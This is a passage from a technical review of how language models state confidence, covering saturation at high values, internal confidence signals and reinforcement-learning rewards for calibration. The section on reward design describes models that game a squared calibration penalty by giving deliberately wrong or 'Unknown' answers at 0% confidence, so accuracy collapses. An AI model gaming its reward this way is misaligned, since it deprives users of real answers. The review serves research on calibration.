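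The measures also differed. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues reported is the area under a curve showing how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are discarded. It is different from the AUROC, and it can rise just because the model gets more questions right. By this measure, GPT-4's stated confidence was about as good as sampling on TriviaQA and SciQ and clearly better on TruthfulQA. Their main result is therefore about calibration, while the hardest problem Xiong and colleagues found was discrimination.

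### Bunching in newer models

Stated confidences still cluster near the top of the scale, and the clustering can be extreme in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50%.

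The AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.683, but they depended on the small share of answers below the ceiling. If 300 answers all have a confidence of 95%, no later correction can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Temperature scaling, for example, would change all 300 scores to the same new number.

Some of this may come from how the models generated the number. Cacioli used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another, with the rest spread over lower numbers. It may write 95% both times, even though lower numbers were much more probable on the second question. Cacioli therefore limits the result to these models under one short prompt, and leaves open whether a better prompt would reveal more.

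Word scales can fail in a different way. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten phrases, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. The prompt told them to classify "the answer above" without reasoning, before they had given one, so they may have skipped answering. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem with nearly the same phrases because they put the model's earlier answer into the prompt and asked only for its confidence.

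Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 77.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. It used both ends of the scale but favored the upper one. Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71. These were 0.16 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.17 and 0.68 with a minimal prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9. None of these scales had a clear advantage overall.

The questions and the set-up can matter much more. Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for Qwen 2.5 7B with the ten phrases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.647 for the instruction-tuned version of that model, using a scale from 0 to 99 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and works. An error that large suggests that the model was highly confident but mostly wrong. The two experiments used different questions and scales, so we can't attribute the whole gap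 to difficulty.

Newer and larger models are still overconfident on hard tasks, including all the models in *Blind Spots* and the agents in *Last Step Matters*.

### Where the number comes from

A model that writes "95%" might be evaluating its answer or just writing a number that people commonly use. Distinguishing the two requires looking at its internal computation. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. Attention lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens but not later ones. The last layer's hidden state at the final token determines what the model writes next.

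Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemma, used this one-way flow. Their prompt contains, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, the request for a confidence rating and a colon, after which the model writes the rating. The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request, because the request comes later. If that state already determines the rating, the model assessed its answer before processing the request.

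The researchers changed hidden states in several ways to see how the stated confidence changed. In steering, they found the direction in which hidden states differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then shifted a single hidden state along it. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

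Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to restore a behavior. Researchers replaced the representation of the answer with an average from other questions, which dropped the model's confidence rating to the lowest category. They then restored a single original hidden state. Restoring the one at the line break recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring the one at the final colon in the later layers recovered nearly all of it. Noising tests whether a hidden state is needed. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average over many questions partly disrupted the ratings.

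These results could still mean that the line break stores the answer's content, which the model later uses to work out its confidence. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions. When they gave a question with a high confidence rating the line-break state from one with a low rating, its rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two questions with high ratings did not have this effect. The line break therefore seems to carry information about confidence itself.

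Finally, the researchers traced how confidence information moves through the model by blocking attention between particular tokens. With the minimal prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break after the answer changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. These results suggest that the model gathers confidence information from the answer's tokens, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

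This is probably only part of the mechanism. Each block left most ratings unchanged, and with the longer ten-phrase prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think that with this prompt the information reached the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between. They found that the token after the answer played a similar role with mathematics problems and MMLU, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small. In Magistral, however, noising that one token had no clear effect, seemingly because the written reasoning also carried the information.

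The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question.

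Although the stated confidence contains additional information, it predicted correctness less well in the same experiments than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). Some of that information must therefore be about something other than whether the answer is right.

### Why the number can still be wrong

A stated probability can be wrong because the model's internal assessment is wrong or because the number does not match that assessment. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for agreement between a model's expressed and internal confidence. This differs from ordinary calibration, since a model can faithfully express high confidence in a misconception.

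Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when it is wrong. They used the 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with questions from PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen (questions that people typed into a search engine). For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that was identical except that the correct answer replaced the wrong one. They measured confidence as the average logit of six high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus that of six low ones.

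Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one raised this measure in some cases and lowered it in others. The researchers focused on cases where it fell sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the truth. They traced the difference to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single token. A small group of these components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated between 74% and 79% of the gap between high and low numbers.

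Replacing the outputs of the top ten components with averages made Llama look far better calibrated on PopQA, cutting its ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But if a model is right 20% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.20 does about as well, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the interventions with ECE, Brier scores and plots of accuracy against confidence. An AUROC would show whether the altered model still tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A gentler intervention, which shifted the components' outputs instead of replacing them, gave a slightly better Brier score of 0.146, so the model may keep some of this ability.

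The case selection also allows another interpretation. A model that has learned a falsehood as fact should be more confident in it than in the truth, so the components may produce confidence in general, for both right and wrong answers. They would still be a sensible place to intervene, but calling them a cause of overconfidence would be too specific.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, ask why a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy even when the model has useful information. They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the model answer each question fifty times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state while the model's own weights stay fixed. The probe predicted how often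 the model would succeed, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

Both worked. For the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, they explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and one can compare two directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

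$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of success separately from the confidence it will state, and that the error arises when it produces the number.

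Perpendicular directions do not prove that the two quantities are unrelated. If hidden states had only two numbers, always equal to each other, a probe that read the first and a probe that read the second would have perpendicular directions, yet their predictions would agree perfectly. In general, the covariance of the two predictions is $u^{\top} \Sigma v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together, so it depends on more than the angle between the directions. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes it less likely that they missed a shared direction, but the two predictions could still be correlated.

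Miao and Ungar also report that the confidence and accuracy directions can become negatively aligned when a single prompt asks the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. For this comparison, they computed each direction differently, subtracting the average hidden state of the low group from that of the high group. With a prompt that asked only for confidence, the two directions were mildly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. With the combined prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. But the combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so if reasoning is the cause, the effect must come from the model's preparation for it.

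To correct the stated number, they use the first probe to predict the chance of success on a question, then steer the model just strongly enough that it should state that prediction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. However, the corrected number comes from the probe, and the model only outputs it. The experiment shows that the information was present in the hidden states, but not that the model could have reported it without help.

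Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap for Gemma 3 4B on trivia. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its hidden states reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

Miao and Ungar's findings are also compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because the two teams asked for confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar mostly asked before the model had answered, while Kumaran and colleagues asked afterwards, when the model could evaluate a particular answer. Stated confidence could track accuracy poorly before the answer and better after it.

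### Whether internal confidence affects what a model does

A model that has an internal sense of its confidence might use it even when reporting it badly. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in their study of abstention, using the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. They first recorded each model's confidence on four-option questions, both from its token probabilities and as a stated category. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

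GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier token-based confidence was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models tested, even though it was worse than token-based confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The assessment behind the stated number therefore seems to be linked to behavior independently of token-based confidence.

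GPT-4o did not use its confidence efficiently when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining on the questions where that confidence was lowest should have raised accuracy much more.

The correlations could have some other cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence away from the abstain option and toward the real answers, and about a quarter from changing how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

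This is good evidence that the steered direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by contrasting questions on which the best answer was far more probable than the abstain option with questions on which the two were closer. Pushing along that direction should therefore make abstaining less probable almost by construction. The estimate of two thirds has the same problem, because a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when that option is to abstain. Taking the direction from questions without an abstain option would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers chose not to do this because steering directions usually work best in the setting they come from.

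In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o abstained far more than instructed. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try twenty rewordings to find one that worked well. A developer who wants a model to abstain below 80% confidence therefore can't assume that writing "80%" in the prompt will produce that threshold.

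### Which parts carry over to another task

Some of these mechanisms work across tasks, so models seem to have a fairly general way of producing a confidence number. Miao and Ungar derived a steering direction for stated confidence from MATH alone and applied it to other questions. On MMLU, it moved Llama's average stated confidence from 3.6% at the strongest downward setting to 76.2% at the strongest upward one. Qwen's average moved much less, from 58.3% to 68.8%. Zhao and colleagues found that eight of the ten most important components in Qwen 2.5 3B on PopQA were also in the top ten on both MMLU and NQOpen.

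Calibrating the stated confidence also requires knowing what value to move it to, and this information is harder to transfer. In their calibration test, Miao and Ungar took the target values from a probe that they had trained, adjusted and tested on separate MATH questions. Their experiments on other datasets show that steering changes stated confidence there, but do not test whether the MATH probe would choose the right targets.

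The strength of an intervention also has to be tuned. For Qwen 2.5 3B on PopQA, Zhao and colleagues got an ECE of 0.245 with a steering strength of 0.3 and 0.111 with a strength of 0.5. A setting that suits hard questions could be badly wrong for easy ones. For example, if the altered Llama really does state about 20% for everything, its confidence is calibrated on PopQA but would be 40 percentage points too low on a task where it gets 60% right.

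The hidden states also don't always contain an accurate estimate of whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar describe the problem as a failure of readout, not a lack of knowledge, which fits their results on MATH. But on the SimpleQA questions in the abstention study, Gemma's hidden states just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, though they predicted both its token-based and its stated confidence fairly well. Even a perfectly faithful report of that internal confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers were right.

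## Training a model to state a calibrated probability

A prompted model tends to state high confidence whether it is right or wrong. Developers can train a model to state more accurate probabilities, and this usually works well on questions like those used in training. It is much less certain that the probabilities stay accurate on other kinds of questions. Lin and colleagues ran the first test of this in 2022, with GPT-3.

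### GPT-3 and arithmetic

The CalibratedMath test suite generates 21 kinds of arithmetic question. Each kind has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and how the numbers are written. GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks, and not in the way a person's would, so the model could not have scored well by imitating human confidence.

The training questions came from about a hundred sub-tasks built on addition and subtraction, including rounding and number sequences. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each, giving about 10,000 examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 19% of a sub-task right, every answer to it was labelled 19%, even the right ones. The model could therefore learn from the labels which kinds of question it was good at, but not which answers within a kind were right.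 Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples, because by then the model's stated confidence was still getting closer to the labels but no closer to the outcomes.

The fine-tuned model was tested on two types of question that were absent from its fine-tuning data. "Multi-answer" questions ask for any one of many correct answers, such as a prime number below 208. "Multiply-divide" questions cover multiplication, division, remainders and percentages. The answers always came from the original GPT-3, so fine-tuning could improve only the confidence scores.

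Lin and colleagues used three comparisons. The first, the "answer logit", is the probability GPT-3 gave its own answer without further training. The second, the "indirect logit", is a trained version of P(True). They added "True/false:" after each answer, fine-tuned GPT-3 on whether that answer was right, and took the probability of "True" as the score. The third is a constant baseline, which gives every answer the single confidence that worked best on the training questions.

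| | Multi-answer, Brier score | Multi-answer, ECE | Multiply-divide, Brier score | Multiply-divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number (trained) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer logit (untrained) | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit (trained) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated numbers are clearly the best on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, they only match the constant on Brier score, and their ECE is more than twice the constant's. The answer logit beats them on both measures there without any training.

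The constant is a weak opponent on Multi-answer because it was set on much harder questions. A tougher comparison is a constant equal to the accuracy on the test set itself, which one can work out from the table. If a task has accuracy $b$ and every answer gets the confidence $c$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |b - c|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = b(1-b) + (b-c)^2$$

Solving these for $b$ gives an average accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Stating the average accuracy for every question in a task would give Brier scores of 0.244 and 0.146, respectively. GPT-3's stated probabilities scored slightly better than this on Multi-answer, so they contained some information about which questions it got right. They scored slightly worse on Multiply-divide.

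Lin and colleagues write that the model "remains moderately calibrated under distribution shift". This description is fair for Multi-answer, where the ECE was about half the constant's, but too favorable for Multiply-divide. The model was underconfident on Multi-answer because the questions were easier than those in training. The results also depended on how the model expressed its confidence. When it used five confidence words instead of percentages, its Brier score improved to 0.127 on Multiply-divide and worsened to 0.290 on Multi-answer.

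They also swapped the sets, training on Multiply-divide. On addition and subtraction, the model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.170, against 0.201 for the constant. On Multi-answer, the probabilities scored 0.363, which was better than the constant's 0.401 but worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would have scored.

Both test sets count as unseen here, but they were similar to the training questions. All were short arithmetic questions in the same layout, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that content and format changed little between training and testing. They suggest history, biology and open conversation as harder tests.

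Fine-tuning may not have been necessary, because GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated when the prompt contained 50 labeled examples, chosen at random for each question. For this comparison, the researchers averaged the five most probable confidence values instead of taking only the top one.

### A reward for the right number

Lin and colleagues trained on labels partly because OpenAI's interface made that easy, though they considered reinforcement learning more principled. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. No one has to decide in advance how confident the model should be in each answer, as long as the scoring rewards calibrated probabilities.

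The squared penalty used in the Brier score does this. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is smallest when $q = p$, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

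Some penalties that look sensible don't train a model to state its true probability of being correct. If a model is correct with probability $p$ and states confidence $q$, the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) averages $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is linear in $q$, so for any $p$ above one half, the model minimizes its average penalty by stating 100%.

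Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then $p$, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. As on most benchmarks, a wrong guess also scores the same as not answering.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

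$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Subtracting the average penalty from the average value of $z$, which is $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is again $q = p$, which gives the model an average score of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model maximizes its average score by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. In principle, then, calibration doesn't reduce accuracy.

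### RLCR on trained and unseen tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, and the unseen tasks were five non-mathematical datasets, including HotpotQA.

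The table compares RLCR with the untrained model, a model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, and a second copy of the model trained as a classifier to predict whether the first copy's answers were right.

| | ECE, trained task | ECE, unseen tasks | Brier score, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
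| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Training on mathematics** | | | | |
| Untrained model | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

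Training for calibration barely reduced accuracy on the trained tasks. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and the gap in mathematics was 0.2 percentage points.

RLCR also roughly halved the ECE on unseen tasks compared with the untrained model, while the right-or-wrong reward made it worse. The AUROC of 0.68 after training on HotpotQA shows that this gain didn't come only from lowering every stated confidence. But the ECE on unseen tasks was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The model trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28 on unseen tasks, which is worse than stating 50% for every answer. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the trained domain is often high in absolute terms.

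The unseen tasks in these averages varied a good deal in how closely they resembled the training data. Trivia questions are fairly similar to HotpotQA, except that they come without paragraphs, while mathematics problems are very different from it. For the model trained on mathematics, nearly all the unseen tasks were very different from the training data.

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on unseen tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking a model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

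They also checked whether the confidences given to competing answers added up to at most 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on unseen tasks, where the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The calibration penalty would not work on its own, because a model could avoid it entirely by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being right, the penalty averages $p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens. Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on four sets of questions using only the squared penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four.

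Adding a reward for correctness does not always fix this. If the penalty counts double, the average reward with honest confidence is

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1)$$

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0, does better. Tan and colleagues saw the predicted pattern on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources. Accuracy fell from 62.7% under the right-or-wrong reward to 53.0% on the easiest questions, and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

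Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wants, since "Unknown" may be a better reply than a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues do not settle when a model should abstain. But the doubled penalty also discourages attempts with a 45% chance of success, and training can also discourage attempts that are much more likely to succeed. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero even on the easiest questions, while on BigMath, another mathematics set, it barely changed. The formula shows which behavior the penalty encourages, but it does not predict when training will produce that behavior.

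Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe. Let a response with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ if it is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. Honest confidence can be optimal only if a small change away from $p$ gains nothing on average, which requires

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

The average reward under honest confidence is $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. Its derivative is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the other terms cancel by the condition above. An answer more likely to be correct therefore gets a higher average reward, as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one at every confidence level. In RLCR, the difference $f(c) - g(c)$ at stated confidence $c$ is $2c$, which is positive for any confidence above zero. With the squared penalty alone, it is $2c - 1$, which is negative when $c$ is below one half. These conditions, together with the requirement that $f$ never falls and $g$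 never rises as confidence grows, define a family of safe rewards.

Some rewards in this family penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. One of the most cautious gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the penalty for a mistake grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. The trained models mostly ranked as expected, with the right-or-wrong reward producing the most overconfidence. But the model trained with the cautious reward answered only 33% of the easiest DeepMath questions correctly, against 53% with the right-or-wrong reward. The cautious reward meets all the conditions, so a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to learn from.

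Tan and colleagues trained and evaluated each model on questions from the same dataset, so their results do not show whether a cautious model would stay cautious on questions from other datasets.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that combined rewards such as RLCR's reduce accuracy. They first show that training Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on correctness raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. They then offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. If right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more probable also raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

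The proof has two limitations. It treats accuracy as fixed, but accuracy also rises as right answers become more probable, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The conflict also concerns the direction of each training step, so it does not contradict Damani and colleagues' result that the best possible model under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated.

Their remedy is DCPO, short for Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A right-or-wrong reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and a calibration reward affects only those after it. For each question the model generates a group of responses. The confidence target for a response mixes the share of right answers in the group, $\bar{z}$, with whether this particular answer was right, $z$:

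$$\text{target} = \lambda \bar{z} + (1-\lambda) z, \qquad R_{\text{confidence}} = -\,|q - \text{target}|$$

The group's share is a steadier signal than a single outcome, while the individual outcome lets the model learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. But Tan and colleagues point out that the mixture is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, $\lambda$ is one half, and the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the confidence with the smallest average error is 0.85, although the true probability is 0.70. In practice the mixture still did better than the group's share alone, with an average ECE of 0.128 against 0.209 on five mathematics benchmarks.

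On those benchmarks, the model was right 60.8% of the time when trained with DCPO, about the same as with the right-or-wrong reward, and 56.5% of the time with RLCR. DCPO and RLCR gave similar calibration, with an ECE of 0.139 for RLCR. DCPO's main advantage in these tests was therefore accuracy, and that advantage may depend on the details of training. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR. In a later study with the same model and a similar set of training problems, RLCR was slightly more accurate than both DCPO and the right-or-wrong reward.

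None of the training examples came from the benchmarks, but the benchmark tasks were close to the training tasks. Ma and colleagues used mathematics problems, including some from the AIME competition for American high-school students, to test models trained on mathematics, and programming problems to test models trained on programming.

### The habit of stating high numbers

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, DCPO and three other methods that reward calibration. They then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks very different from mathematics, covering factual questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles.

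Wang and colleagues also explain why reward training may fail to produce useful numbers. Before any such training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Training therefore starts with the bunching at the top of the scale that researchers see in prompted models, and they found that this bunching largely persists. As RLCR training went on, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model kept choosing among a few values and only changed how often it used each one.

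The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for that value, through its logit $\eta_i$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. Stating 30% earns a much better reward, but the training signal toward it is only 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. With the 99-to-1 split, a group of eight responses would also usually contain no statement of 30%.

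A model that states only a few high confidence values cannot lower its confidence much on harder questions. The RLCR-trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, adds a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target probability halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which average out to the success rate of 0.6 across all 50. DCPO uses the same kind of mixture, but CalibSFT's training examples show the model low probabilities that it would rarely have produced itself.

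Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues draw the same number of examples for each target value, so that the model trains on the whole scale. The model learns to state confidence from both right and wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | Brier score, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
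| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.728 |

DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR in mathematics but slightly worse on the other tasks, so separating the two rewards did not help with transfer. Starting from CalibSFT did help, lowering the Brier scores of all five reward methods on the non-mathematical tasks from above 0.25 to below it. A gap remained, however, and for RLCR with CalibSFT the ECE was still about twice as high on unseen tasks as in mathematics.

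Fine-tuning alone nearly halved the ECE on the other tasks but lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's stated probabilities fell to a more realistic level but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the AUROC above its original value.

### Training without examples of doubt

A smaller experiment had already shown the need for low-confidence examples. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single response, how reliably it answers a question when sampled repeatedly. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success before collecting any results, so that neither could be changed unnoticed if the experiment failed.

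It failed by those criteria. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. The cause was a filter meant to keep the model from learning wrong answers. It removed every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, which also removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Almost all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to state that number.

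Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come merely from practice with the format. But Cacioli's main model now almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%, a gap of 17 or 18 percentage points in each case. This is probably because 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten, and Cacioli did not balance the targets as Wang and colleagues later did.

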